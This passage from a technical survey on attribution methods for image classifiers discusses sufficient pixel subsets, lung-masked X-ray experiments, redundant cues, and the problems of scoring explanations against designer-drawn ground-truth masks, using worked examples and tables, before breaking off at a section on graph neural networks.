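In that second study, Carter and colleagues asked whether the evidence in these subsets would make sense to a person. They call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. They ranked each picture's pixels by backward selection, kept the top 5% (about 51 pixels), and set the rest to zero.

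| Network | Accuracy on full pictures | On its chosen 5% | On a random 5% | New network trained and tested on the chosen 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

Four people who saw 100 pictures with only 5% of the pixels visible named the right class for 19.2% of them, where guessing would give 10%. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels visible and to 68.2% with half. The networks were slightly more confident on the 5% pictures than on the full ones.

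When Carter and colleagues kept 10% of the pixels in ImageNet images, Inception v3's accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 73.9%, but ResNet50's fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. Inception's sufficient subsets often lay outside the object. For a pizza they followed the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they consisted of sky.

The last column of the table shows the results of a retraining test. Carter and colleagues used it to check whether the sparse pixels contain real information about the classes or only work because of an oddity of one network. They trained new networks on only these pixels and found almost no loss of accuracy on test pictures treated the same way. They conclude that the pixels are valid statistical signals in the dataset.

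Carter and colleagues' supplementary results suggest a different reading, because accuracy depended mostly on which network had chosen the pixels. A ResNet20 trained on pixels chosen by ResNet18 reached 94.9%, which is better than ResNet20 does with full pictures. A ResNet18 trained on ResNet20's pixels reached only 92.5%, well below its usual accuracy. Backward selection keeps the pixels that best support the class the source network predicted, and it was applied to the test pictures too, so the pattern of visible pixels can reveal the source network's prediction, whatever the pixels themselves show. The choice of pixels also mattered less on ImageNet than one might expect. A new Inception v3 reached 71.4% with the chosen 10% of pixels and 64.5% with a random 10%.

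The subsets did not transfer to other networks trained on full pictures. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same pixels, an identically trained ResNet18 with different random starting weights scored 25.8%, while ResNet20 and VGG16 scored 29.2% and 27.5%. Carter and colleagues infer that many different patterns are enough to classify CIFAR-10 and that each network learns its own. This fits the underdetermination described in the previous section, but another explanation is possible. None of these networks was trained on mostly blank pictures, so a search through a huge number of them may find some that one network happens to classify confidently, for reasons that have little to do with how it classifies full pictures.

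The search procedure also affects where the subset lies. ResNet20's pixels clustered along the bottom border of the pictures until Carter and colleagues made the procedure break ties at random, which moved the pixels towards the centre. Both sets of pixels were sufficient. A sufficient subset therefore shows that the network can reach its answer from those pixels alone, but not that it relies on them when the rest of the picture is there.

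### Sufficient pixels in newer networks

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 image networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They used the program ReX, which covers large blocks of a picture in different combinations and divides the useful blocks into smaller ones. ReX ranks pixels by how much they contribute to keeping the network's original class, then uncovers them in that order until the network gives that class again, whatever its confidence.

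The average sufficient set covered about 5% of the picture for the largest ConvNeXt and EVA networks and 23% to 25% for the Inception family. The position of the set also varied between networks. For a picture of a seashell, most networks needed pixels near the top of the shell, but ResNet152 needed a few pixels elsewhere. Some pictures had several separate sufficient sets for the same network, and Kelly and colleagues analysed only the highest-ranked one.

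They suggest that the small sets of the largest networks may indicate overfitting. But they also say that set size seems to reflect how well a network handles covered pictures, so a small set would be a sign of robustness. The networks with the smallest sets were also more accurate than the Inception networks, so overfitting seems the less likely explanation.

Sizes are also hard to compare across studies. For Inception v3, Carter and colleagues needed on average 9% of the picture to reach 90% confidence, whereas Kelly and colleagues needed 24% just to keep the predicted class ranked first. The studies used different pictures and different versions of the trained network, but Carter and colleagues' finer search probably accounts for some of the gap. The size of a sufficient set is at best an upper limit on how much the network needs. The two studies also found opposite results for misclassified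 pictures, which had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones on CIFAR-10 and larger ones on ImageNet.

Even when a few pixels are enough for a network to recognize an object, revealing more of the picture can change its answer. Kelly and Chockler give an example from ResNet50. A small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug was enough for the class "ladybug", and so was the full photograph. When they added at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph to the small set, the network's answer changed to a newt. They therefore define a stricter kind of sufficient explanation, which must keep the class under all of a chosen collection of ways to fill in the rest of the input. The strictest version allows the other features to take any values.

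Kelly and Chockler also looked at confidence, since a sufficient set of pixels can preserve the classification while the network loses nearly all its confidence. ResNet50 classified one photograph as a washbasin with confidence 0.6, but with only the sufficient pixels visible, its confidence was 0.04. They call an explanation 1-complete if it is sufficient and necessary and also reproduces the original confidence. For the washbasin, this took 82% of the picture. A smaller complete set had already reached a confidence of 0.76, so some of the pixels added after that lowered it.

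Across three networks and three datasets, ReX's sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the picture and its 1-complete sets about 53%. When Kelly and Chockler ranked the pixels by LIME instead, the averages were 14% and 54%. A network may therefore need a few per cent of the picture or about half of it, depending on whether the explanation has to preserve only the class or the confidence as well. Both figures are valid, but a mask of the whole object suits only one of them.

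### X-rays without lungs

Medical images allow a more direct test, because doctors know where the evidence for a disease should be. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs). Separate networks were trained on full images, on images with the lungs covered, and on images with everything except the lungs covered. For both kinds of covering, they used the exact outline of the lungs in some versions and a rectangle around them in others, because a lung-shaped black patch still reveals the lung's shape.

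They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. Chance is 0.5. When training and test images had the same masking, every network had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 for effusion, even when a rectangle hid the lungs. For pneumonia, networks trained and tested on images with the lungs hidden still reached at least 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks also used other information in the images. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs or their surrounding rectangle removed identified only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

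The networks trained on full images also did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, where the AUC for some conditions was near or below chance. This is strong evidence that they can use something outside the lungs, but the comparison is uneven because removing the lungs leaves most of an X-ray intact, while keeping only the lungs produces a mostly black picture unlike anything in training. Sourget and colleagues found that the similarity between the networks' internal representations of masked and full images was 0.90 without the lungs and 0.76 with only the lungs. Some of the failure on the lungs alone may therefore come from the unfamiliar picture. Accuracy improved a lot when the visible region was the rectangle, which includes tissue between and beside the lungs.

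Networks trained on images without the lungs avoid the problem of unfamiliar images, but they are different networks from the original. Their success shows that the dataset contains evidence outside the lungs. Testing whether the original network uses that evidence requires altering the images given to that network.

The second task, detecting the eye disease glaucoma from photographs of the retina, seemed to go better. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested with only the disc visible had an AUC of 0.78, against 0.68 for full images and 0.58 for images without the disc. But the relevant sign is the ratio between the disc and the cup at its centre, not the size of the disc alone. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible region for only one of the two classes, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0 at the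 smallest enlargement, so the network was evidently sensitive to the size of the region. SHAP highlighted the disc, which looks right to a doctor, but a heatmap can't show whether the network used the ratio or the size.

### Two cues that say the same thing

The X-ray networks sometimes had more than one source of evidence. For an enlarged heart, SHAP highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker. A small example shows how attribution methods treat such cases. Let $a$ and $b$ be two cues, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the network compute

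$$f(a,b) = a + b - ab.$$

This equals 1 if at least one cue is present and 0 otherwise. An input with both cues has $a = b = 1$, and the baseline is $(0,0)$.

The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is 0 at this input, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is also 0. Occlusion covers one cue at a time. Covering $a$ changes the output by $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$, and covering $b$ also leaves it unchanged. Both methods therefore score each cue as irrelevant, even though the network has no other evidence.

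Integrated gradients follows the line $(t,t)$ from the baseline to the input. The gradient with respect to $a$ on this line is $1 - t$, so the score is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and $b$ gets the same. For the Shapley value, adding $a$ first raises the output by 1 and adding it after $b$ raises it by 0, which averages to 1/2. As Sarpong and Commey point out, occlusion is a single term of the Shapley calculation, the one in which all the other features are already present. With redundant cues, that is exactly where a feature adds nothing.

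The table compares a network that ignores $b$ and computes $f = a$ with one that needs both cues and computes $f = ab$. Each pair of numbers gives the scores for $a$ and $b$.

| | Either cue is enough, $a + b - ab$ | Both needed, $ab$ | Only $a$ used, $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
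| Minimal sufficient sets | {a} and {b} | {a, b} | {a} |
| Minimal necessary sets | {a, b} | {a} and {b} | {a} |

All four attribution methods agree when the network uses only one cue. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value also give credit to both cues in the other two networks, but they don't show whether one cue would be enough. Gradients and occlusion do distinguish these two networks, but they give no credit to redundant cues. If a network could recognise a square from any one of its four corners, occluding one corner at a time would give a blank map, while the Shapley value would give each corner 1/4.

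A zero score therefore has at least two meanings. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes features that a function never depends on from those it does not depend on at or near a particular input. The cue $b$ never matters in the network $f = a$, whereas in the redundant network it has no effect while $a$ is present but would matter if $a$ were absent.

A search that reports one sufficient subset may return {a} both for the redundant network and for the network $f = a$, which ignores $b$, so a reader can't tell them apart from that subset alone. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes two scores that help distinguish them. One measures how much confidence the network loses when only the top features are kept, and the other measures how much it loses when those features are removed. For the redundant network with $a$ as the top feature, both losses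 are zero. For $f = a$, the first loss is also zero, but the network loses all its confidence when $a$ is removed.

### Three reasons for low coverage

Coverage is the share of a ground-truth mask that an explanation highlights. If the mask contains both cues and the explanation marks only one, coverage is 50%. There are three possible reasons:

- **The network ignores the rest.** The explanation is then complete, and the mask contains features the network does not use.
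- **The network has redundant evidence.** The explanation shows one sufficient part and omits others that would also be enough.
- **The method trims the map.** The network uses the remaining features, but the method has a penalty on size and leaves out those that contribute little.

Many methods that search for masks penalize the mask's area. In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train a small network to produce a mask that preserves an image classifier's predicted class and internal activations. With a heavy penalty on area, the masks kept about 2% to 5% of the pixels. For one photograph of a dog, with the same classifier, the mask covered a small patch under a heavy penalty and the entire dog under a light one.

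Other designs set the mask's size more directly. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, test masks that cover between 2.5% and 20% of the picture. If an object fills half the picture, these masks can cover at most 40% of it, whatever the network uses. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, let the procedure learn the mask's size but penalize each increase.

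Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train the mask together with the classifier. They say that without a sparsity term the mask would likely keep the entire image. Their term pushes each image's mask values towards a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5, whose mean is $0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) \approx 0.29$. The target is therefore to keep about 29% of each image, whether the object is large or small.

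A third toy network shows how trimming works. Let $f = 0.9a + 0.1b$, so the network uses both cues but relies mostly on $a$. Suppose a method picks the set $S$ that minimises

$$-f(x_S) + \lambda |S|,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of cues in the set and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. With $\lambda = 0.2$, adding $b$ would raise the output by 0.1 and cost 0.2, so the method leaves it out. It then marks a single cue for this network, for the redundant network and for the one that ignores $b$. Covering each cue in turn separates them:

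| Network | Output with only $b$ covered | Output with only $a$ covered | Set chosen at $\lambda = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores $b$: $a$ | 1 | 0 | {a} |
| Redundant: $a + b - ab$ | 1 | 1 | {a} or {b} |
| Uses $b$ a little: $0.9a + 0.1b$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | {a, b} |

Covering only the highlighted part of the picture tests for redundancy. If the prediction stays the same, the rest of the picture contains enough evidence by itself, and a new search there should find it. Step 4 of backward selection does this. Byra and Skibbe similarly penalize overlap with earlier masks, so each new mask has to highlight evidence elsewhere. They also found that restarting their method from different random weights sometimes gave masks that did not overlap at all, which is an easily obtained first sign of redundancy.

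If the prediction is lost, the next test is to keep the highlighted part and alter the rest. This test must measure the output rather than the predicted class, since a drop from 1 to 0.9 leaves the class unchanged. If the output changes, the network uses features that the map omits. If it stays the same for many different alterations, the network probably ignores those features. Lowering the penalty $\lambda$ is also a useful check, but only while $\lambda$ stays above zero. At $\lambda = 0$, the method can add $b$ without penalty even if the network ignores it. The mask that grew to cover the whole dog is therefore not evidence that the classifier used the whole dog.

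Both tests should alter features in groups, because covering small pieces one at a time can miss redundancy, as it did with the two cues. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found the same problem among the internal components of transformers trained on two sequence tasks. Removing a group of components together did 14 times as much damage as the individual removals predicted.

The tests give less clear results on photographs than on toy networks. A grey patch may change the prediction because it looks strange, so it helps to repeat the test with other fillings, such as a blurred copy or part of another picture. Since nobody can test every combination of pixels, a finding that the network ignores a region applies only to the alterations tried. The causes can also occur together. For example, a network might use two corners redundantly and ignore the other two, while the explanation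 method leaves out the edges next to them.

### Evidence that is not in the picture

All these tests assume that the evidence is somewhere in the picture. Suppose the network that separates squares from circles has only a corner detector, with output $c = 1$ if there is a corner and 0 if there is none. It can score the class "circle" as $1 - c$. It then classifies a picture of a circle correctly because the picture contains no corner, so there is no region to highlight. The network also classifies a blank picture as "circle", so backward selection returns no sufficient subset. With the blank picture as the baseline, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give scores that sum to zero, because the network's output is the same for the circle and the blank picture.

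*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes encoded absences. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative connection from a neuron that detects the concept and some other source of positive activation. The paper's example is dog breed recognition, where a network can support "Irish setter" by detecting a setter's features and also by finding no snout typical of another breed.

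An attribution map for a picture of a setter can't highlight the missing snout. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the attribution for the class "Irish setter" on pictures of other classes, where the snout is present. The snout should get a negative attribution there because it lowers the network's score for "Irish setter". In the shapes example, this means computing the attribution for "circle" on a picture of a square. The circle score is 1 for the blank baseline and 0 for the square, so the corner gets an attribution of −1.

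Hesse and colleagues tested the idea on a small network they had built by hand to distinguish left-to-right motion from motion in both directions. One of its outputs responds to rightward motion and is suppressed by leftward motion. Ordinary attribution on sequences with only rightward motion showed the response but missed the suppression. Attribution on sequences with motion in both directions revealed the role of leftward motion. The method needs attribution maps that keep the sign of each score, but many maps show only its size. Hesse and colleagues also caution that a negative score may be noise, so it does not prove an encoded absence by itself.

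A dataset designer would still draw the ground-truth mask for a circle around its outline. Any heatmap that matched this mask would incorrectly describe what the network with only a corner detector does.

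## Scoring explanations against a mask drawn by the dataset's designer

Tests of attribution methods on synthetic data usually follow the same five steps:

1. Write a program that generates inputs and labels them by a known classification rule.
2. Mark the features in each input that determine its label. These form the ground-truth mask.
3. Train a network until it labels almost all new inputs correctly.
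4. Compute attribution maps for its predictions with each method under test.
5. Score every map by how well it matches the mask, and rank the methods by their average scores.

In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), networks learn to tell a T-shaped tetromino from an L-shaped one in noisy 8×8 images, and the pixels of the tetrominoes are the ground truth. In the simplest version, the shapes always appear in the same places, so a single pixel that only one of them covers gives some evidence of the label. A network gains from using the other pixels only because noise makes any single pixel unreliable.

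The designer draws the mask in step 2, before the network exists, so it is a designed ground truth.

### The scores

Let $a_j$ be the attribution score of pixel $j$, with negative scores set to zero, and let $M$ be the set of pixels in the mask.

The pointing game looks only at the highest-scoring pixel. A map scores a hit if that pixel lies in the mask, and a method's result is its share of hits over all pictures. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point out that always choosing the centre of the picture already does well on ordinary photographs. They introduced two scores that use more of the map. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that lies in the mask:

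$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Relevance rank accuracy ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. If the mask has $K$ pixels, let $T$ be the $K$ highest-scoring pixels in the picture. Then

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T \cap M|}{|M|}.$$

Other scores compare the mask with a set $A$ of highlighted pixels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A \cup M|}.$$

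Recall is coverage, and IoU stands for intersection over union. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is never more than twice the smaller of the two. Because attribution maps have graded scores, researchers must either choose a threshold above which a score counts as "highlighted" or adapt the formulas. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) adapt the formulas in *AttributionLab*, and their version of precision equals mass accuracy for maps without negative scores.

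Cosine similarity treats the map and the mask as two long lists of numbers. With $g_j = 1$ inside the mask and $g_j = 0$ outside,

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{\sum_j a_j g_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}}.$$

If the map contains only zeros and ones, this equals $\sqrt{PR}$.

These scores are still common. *READ* (2026), which tests attribution methods for video, reports the pointing game, the share of positive attribution inside boxes around hands and objects, and the overlap (IoU) between the annotated objects and the quarter of pixels with the highest attribution. Selecting a fixed share of pixels limits the IoU for small objects. A quarter of a 224×224 picture is 12,544 pixels, so even a perfect map of a 1,600-pixel object could not exceed an IoU of 0.13.

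### A correct map of one corner

Suppose a 224×224 picture contains a filled 40×40 square (1,600 pixels), the designer's mask covers the whole square, and the network uses only a 5×5 patch in one corner. One attribution map, the corner map, gives a score of 1 to those 25 pixels and 0 to all others, so it describes the network exactly. Another, the full map, gives 1 to every pixel of the square.

All 25 pixels of the corner map lie in the mask, so its precision is 1. Its recall is 25/1,600, or 1.6%, which gives an F1 of about 0.03. The cosine similarity is $25/(5 \times 40) = 0.125$. The full map scores 1 on all four measures, although the network uses only 25 of the 1,600 pixels that the map highlights. The table also gives both maps' scores against those 25 pixels.

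| Score | Corner map against the square | Full map against the square | Corner map against the corner | Full map against the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Mass accuracy, precision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.047 | 1 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Recall | 0.016 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.031 | 1 | 1 | 0.031 |
| IoU | 0.016 | 1 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

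(Where pixels tie, the table gives the expected result of choosing among them at random.)

With the designer's mask, the pointing game, mass accuracy and precision do not distinguish the two maps, while rank accuracy, recall, F1, IoU and cosine similarity rank the wrong map higher. With the corner as the mask, every score except recall ranks the right map higher.

The example even favours the correct map, because it places all the evidence inside the square. The 25 pixels have the same colour as the rest of the square and form a corner only because of the border with the background, so a network that detects the corner probably also uses pixels just outside the square. If it uses a 10×10 window centred on the tip of the corner, only 25 of those 100 pixels lie in the mask. A correct map then has a precision and mass accuracy of 25%, so these scores also rank it below the full map.

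### A trained network that used only part of the evidence

Zhang and colleagues trained a network that did something similar. Their dataset had one image per class. The first image contained a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the second image contained a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The designed ground truth included both objects in each image. After training, the network classified both images correctly.

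They then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the object at the edge. The network was right on both images with edge objects and on one of the two with central objects, which is no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it relied only on the edge objects.

That conclusion goes slightly too far. The network got one of the two images right, so it gave the same answer for both central objects, but they may still have affected its confidence. An image without its edge object is also unlike anything in the training data. Swapping the central objects while leaving the edge objects in place would be a better test. And since two training images barely constrain a network, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with large datasets. It is still a counterexample to the claim that a network with perfect accuracy must use all the designed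 evidence. Zhang and colleagues respond by setting a network's weights by hand, so that they know which pixels it uses.

### CLEVR-XAI

CLEVR-XAI is a much larger benchmark in which a network answers questions about 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each showing 3 to 10 simple solid objects on a plain grey surface. For a simple question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the mask covers only the object the question is about. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones, which involve comparisons, positions or counting.

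This test is harder than one that uses pictures of a single object. A method can't do well by marking the centre or by marking every object, because the relevant object changes with the question. The grey surface carries no information about the answer, so attribution there is suspicious.

Arras and colleagues tested a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives average scores for some of the methods on correctly answered simple questions, using first the target object and then all objects in the scene as the mask. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network.

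| Method | Mass, target | Rank, target | Mass, all objects | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Arras and colleagues chose mass and rank accuracy because, they say, IoU favours maps that cover an object's whole surface, while a classifier may rely on only parts of it. Mass accuracy largely avoids this problem, but rank accuracy always requires as many pixels as the mask contains, which is why the corner map scored only 0.047.

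With all objects as the mask, integrated gradients placed 97% of its attribution on objects, but its rank accuracy was only 0.72. On average, then, 28% of the object pixels scored lower than the background pixels that took their places among the top $K$, even though the whole background received only 3% of the attribution. Large parts of the objects therefore received almost no attribution. The network may not have used those parts, or the method may have missed them, and we can't tell which from the mask.

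Grad-CAM scored low partly because its maps are coarse. Its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when Arras and colleagues kept only questions about objects of more than 1,000 pixels. Scores also depend heavily on a method's settings. Integrated gradients reached a mass accuracy of 0.71 with a grey baseline but only 0.27 with the more usual black one. For each method, Arras and colleagues chose the settings that scored highest against the mask. If the mask does not mark what the network uses, this tuning selects settings that match the designer's expectations.

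To check that the masks were valid, they looked separately at questions about colour, since the network can find an object's colour only on the object itself. The scores hardly changed, with mass accuracy going from 0.85 to 0.87 for LRP and from 0.71 to 0.70 for integrated gradients. They infer that the network focuses on the target object whatever the question. This is reasonable evidence about which object the network uses, although it relies on the same attribution methods that the benchmark is meant to test. It is much weaker evidence that the network uses the *whole* object, because each object has a single colour and a few pixels are enough to answer the question once the network has found the object.

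The ranking also conflicts with an earlier test by other researchers, who replaced a network's weights with random ones and checked whether the attribution maps changed. Gradient and Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed, almost the opposite of the CLEVR-XAI result. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation test is too far removed from the prediction task. In their own results, about 80% of the attribution that guided backpropagation placed on objects was on the target, so its maps clearly depend on the question. This gives the method some support, although a method can find the right object and still mark the wrong pixels within it.

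Arras and colleagues say there is no unique way to define the objects relevant to a complex question, so they made several masks. LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.82 with the narrowest mask to 0.96 with the mask covering all objects. They left out "Is there a …?" questions when the answer was "no", because the scene then contains no matching object. They also acknowledge that the masks exclude shadows, which the network could use to recognise shapes.

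### What high accuracy can guarantee

Researchers usually defend a designed mask by arguing that the network is almost always right and that the background does not predict the label. Networks reached around 99% accuracy on the shapes dataset by Domeniconi and colleagues, which is a good test of this defence because it controls the background carefully. The shared backgrounds are crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, and the training and test pictures use different scenes.

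Let $U$ be the set of pixels that the network uses. If the background is uninformative and the network is accurate, most of $U$ must lie on or near the shape, so roughly $U \subseteq M$. The mask $M$ is the model ground truth only if $M \subseteq U$ also holds, meaning that the network uses every marked pixel. Neither high accuracy nor an uninformative background supports this, since one well-placed part of the outline can be enough to identify the shape.

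The defence therefore rules out cues elsewhere in the picture but not local cues within the object. It justifies penalising a map for attribution far from the shape, as precision does, but not for incomplete coverage. Domeniconi and colleagues score maps by cosine similarity, which penalises both. The score can also change while the network's strategy stays the same. If a network uses one corner, a correct map scores 0.125 on the filled square above. On an empty square of the same size with a one-pixel outline, the mask has 156 pixels, 9 of them in the corner patch, so a correct map scores 0.24.

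An error in the mask can also spread to other tests. Domeniconi and colleagues use cosine similarity to judge metrics that do not need a mask. One of these, ROAD, alters the highest-scoring pixels and, separately, the lowest-scoring ones, then compares the network's confidence in the two cases. If a network uses only a corner of the image, ROAD may correctly give a higher score to a map that highlights that corner, but its disagreement with the mask then counts against it. Their own metric, ARCC, which combines ROAD with measures of how small and how stable a map is, agreed best with the masks. They repeated the comparison on a dataset of artificial birds, where the reference score depends partly on how the network responds when a part of the bird is missing. ARCC and ROAD did about equally well on that dataset. A simpler metric, Average Drop, did worst on both datasets, so that result is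 more secure than ARCC's lead.

Some conclusions from designed data hold even if the network uses only part of the mask. In the task by Mamalakis and colleagues, a network decides whether square or circular frames cover more area. Any part of a circle that the network uses should count against the answer "squares", but one version of LRP gave positive scores to both kinds of frame. Mamalakis and colleagues trace this to its formula, which passes the sign of the output back to every input. In their examples, this version's maps correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the designed ground truth, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for a version that combines two LRP rules. Unlike the sign error, the size of these correlations depends on the masks.

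### Masks of the distinguishing part

A designer can reduce the problem by marking only the part of the object that differs between classes. Arras and colleagues describe a benchmark of synthetic flowers in which the classes differ mainly in the colour of the petals or the stem. The mask covers only that part, and the score is the IoU between the mask and the explanation. The mask therefore leaves out parts that all the classes share, which a network has no reason to use. But if a flower's petals are all one colour, a network can identify the class from a small patch of petal, and an explanation that correctly marks only that patch has a low IoU.

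For shapes, it is harder to say which part is distinctive. Suppose the designer of the square dataset marks a 5×5 patch at each of the four corners. For the network that uses one corner, the correct map now has a recall of 25%, an F1 of 0.4 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. The full map has an F1 of only 0.12, because most of its pixels fall outside the new mask, so the correct map now ranks higher, as it should. But a network might recognise squares by the middle of one straight edge, which also separates them from circles. A correct map of that network would score zero, and the full map would again rank higher. A narrower mask improves the test only if the designer guesses correctly what the network has learned.

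### Whether the score grades the method or the network

When a map does not match the mask, either the explanation or the network may be at fault. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that nobody can tell which from a single map. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) raises the same issue for scores based on designed data.

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that these scores mainly measure the model. They trained a network to detect conditions in chest X-rays, then fine-tuned two versions of it. They penalized one version when its Grad-CAM map did not match masks drawn by radiologists, and the other when its map did not point outside those masks. Both versions had an AUC of 0.87 for detecting an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of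 the chest), but Grad-CAM's hit rate, a form of the pointing game, was 0.93 for the first and 0.00 for the second. The original network had an AUC of 0.83 and a hit rate of 0.36.

Both versions used the same explanation method and had the same AUC, so a poor hit rate alone can't be evidence against Grad-CAM. However, the fine-tuning acted directly on the Grad-CAM maps, and the experiment does not show whether it changed which parts of the X-ray the network uses or only how Grad-CAM represents them. The effect was also much smaller when Baniecki and colleagues repeated the experiment with three architectures and four other methods, which score individual pixels. The gap in rank accuracy between the two versions ranged from about zero to 0.24, and for LRP it was always close to zero. In their statistical analysis, the choice of method affected the size of the gap about as much as the choice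 of architecture. The results therefore support their more careful statement that the scores measure the combination of model and explanation method.

One remedy is to measure the network's response separately. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines networks that estimate from ultrasound videos how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. Two architectures placed attribution inside an expert's outline of the left ventricle at 3.55 and 4.20 times the chance level, a modest difference. According to the paper, such overlap only compares a map with an annotation and doesn't test the model. The paper adds a score based on removing parts of the input. This score separated the two architectures and varied eight times less between training runs.

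The regions people select often overlap with the evidence the network uses. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), blurring or replacing regions that people selected reduced a classifier's output much more than doing the same to random regions of equal area. Altering the regions in a trained network's masks reduced the output even more, although those masks agreed less well with people's choices.

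Other researchers assume the explanation is correct and use object masks to judge the network. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a synthetic dataset of traffic signs, uses the pixel ratio, the share of positive attribution that lies on the sign. This is the same measure as mass accuracy. Many developers treat a high ratio as evidence that the classifier is healthy and a low one as evidence that it relies on misleading backgrounds.

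In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with six versions of the dataset, each with 82 kinds of sign. Three versions showed signs in their usual surroundings, such as wildlife warnings in the countryside, and the other three showed them in random surroundings. The researchers trained three architectures on each version and computed the pixel ratio with SHAP and Grad-CAM.

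With SHAP, training on the usual surroundings lowered the ratio in eight of nine comparisons, but by less than 0.03. The networks trained this way were also more accurate on signs in their usual surroundings, by at most about 0.04 percentage points. So they had learned to use the background a little, and it helped them on such pictures. Grad-CAM gave less consistent results. For one architecture with frontal views, the ratio was higher for the network trained on the usual surroundings, the reverse of the SHAP result.

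The task had a larger effect. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape, the SHAP ratio rose by 0.03 to 0.08. They suggest that a network uses the border between the sign and the background when it has to distinguish triangles from circles, but doesn't need to when every sign is a triangle. These networks also had 25 classes instead of 82, which may explain part of the rise. But if they are right about the border, a lower ratio can mean that a network is using the sign's shape, as people do.

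A high ratio can also be misleading. The network that uses 25 pixels inside the corner of a square has a perfect pixel ratio of 1, but it may fail if something covers that corner.

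## Graph networks and planted motifs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. A graph neural network, or GNN, keeps a list of numbers for each node, which at first describes only the node itself, such as its chemical element. In each layer, every node combines the numbers of its neighbours and uses the result to update its own. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write this step, known as message passing, as

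$$x_v^{(\ell)} = f_{\text{update}}\Bigl(f_{\text{aggregate}}\bigl\{x_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\bigr\}\Bigr),$$

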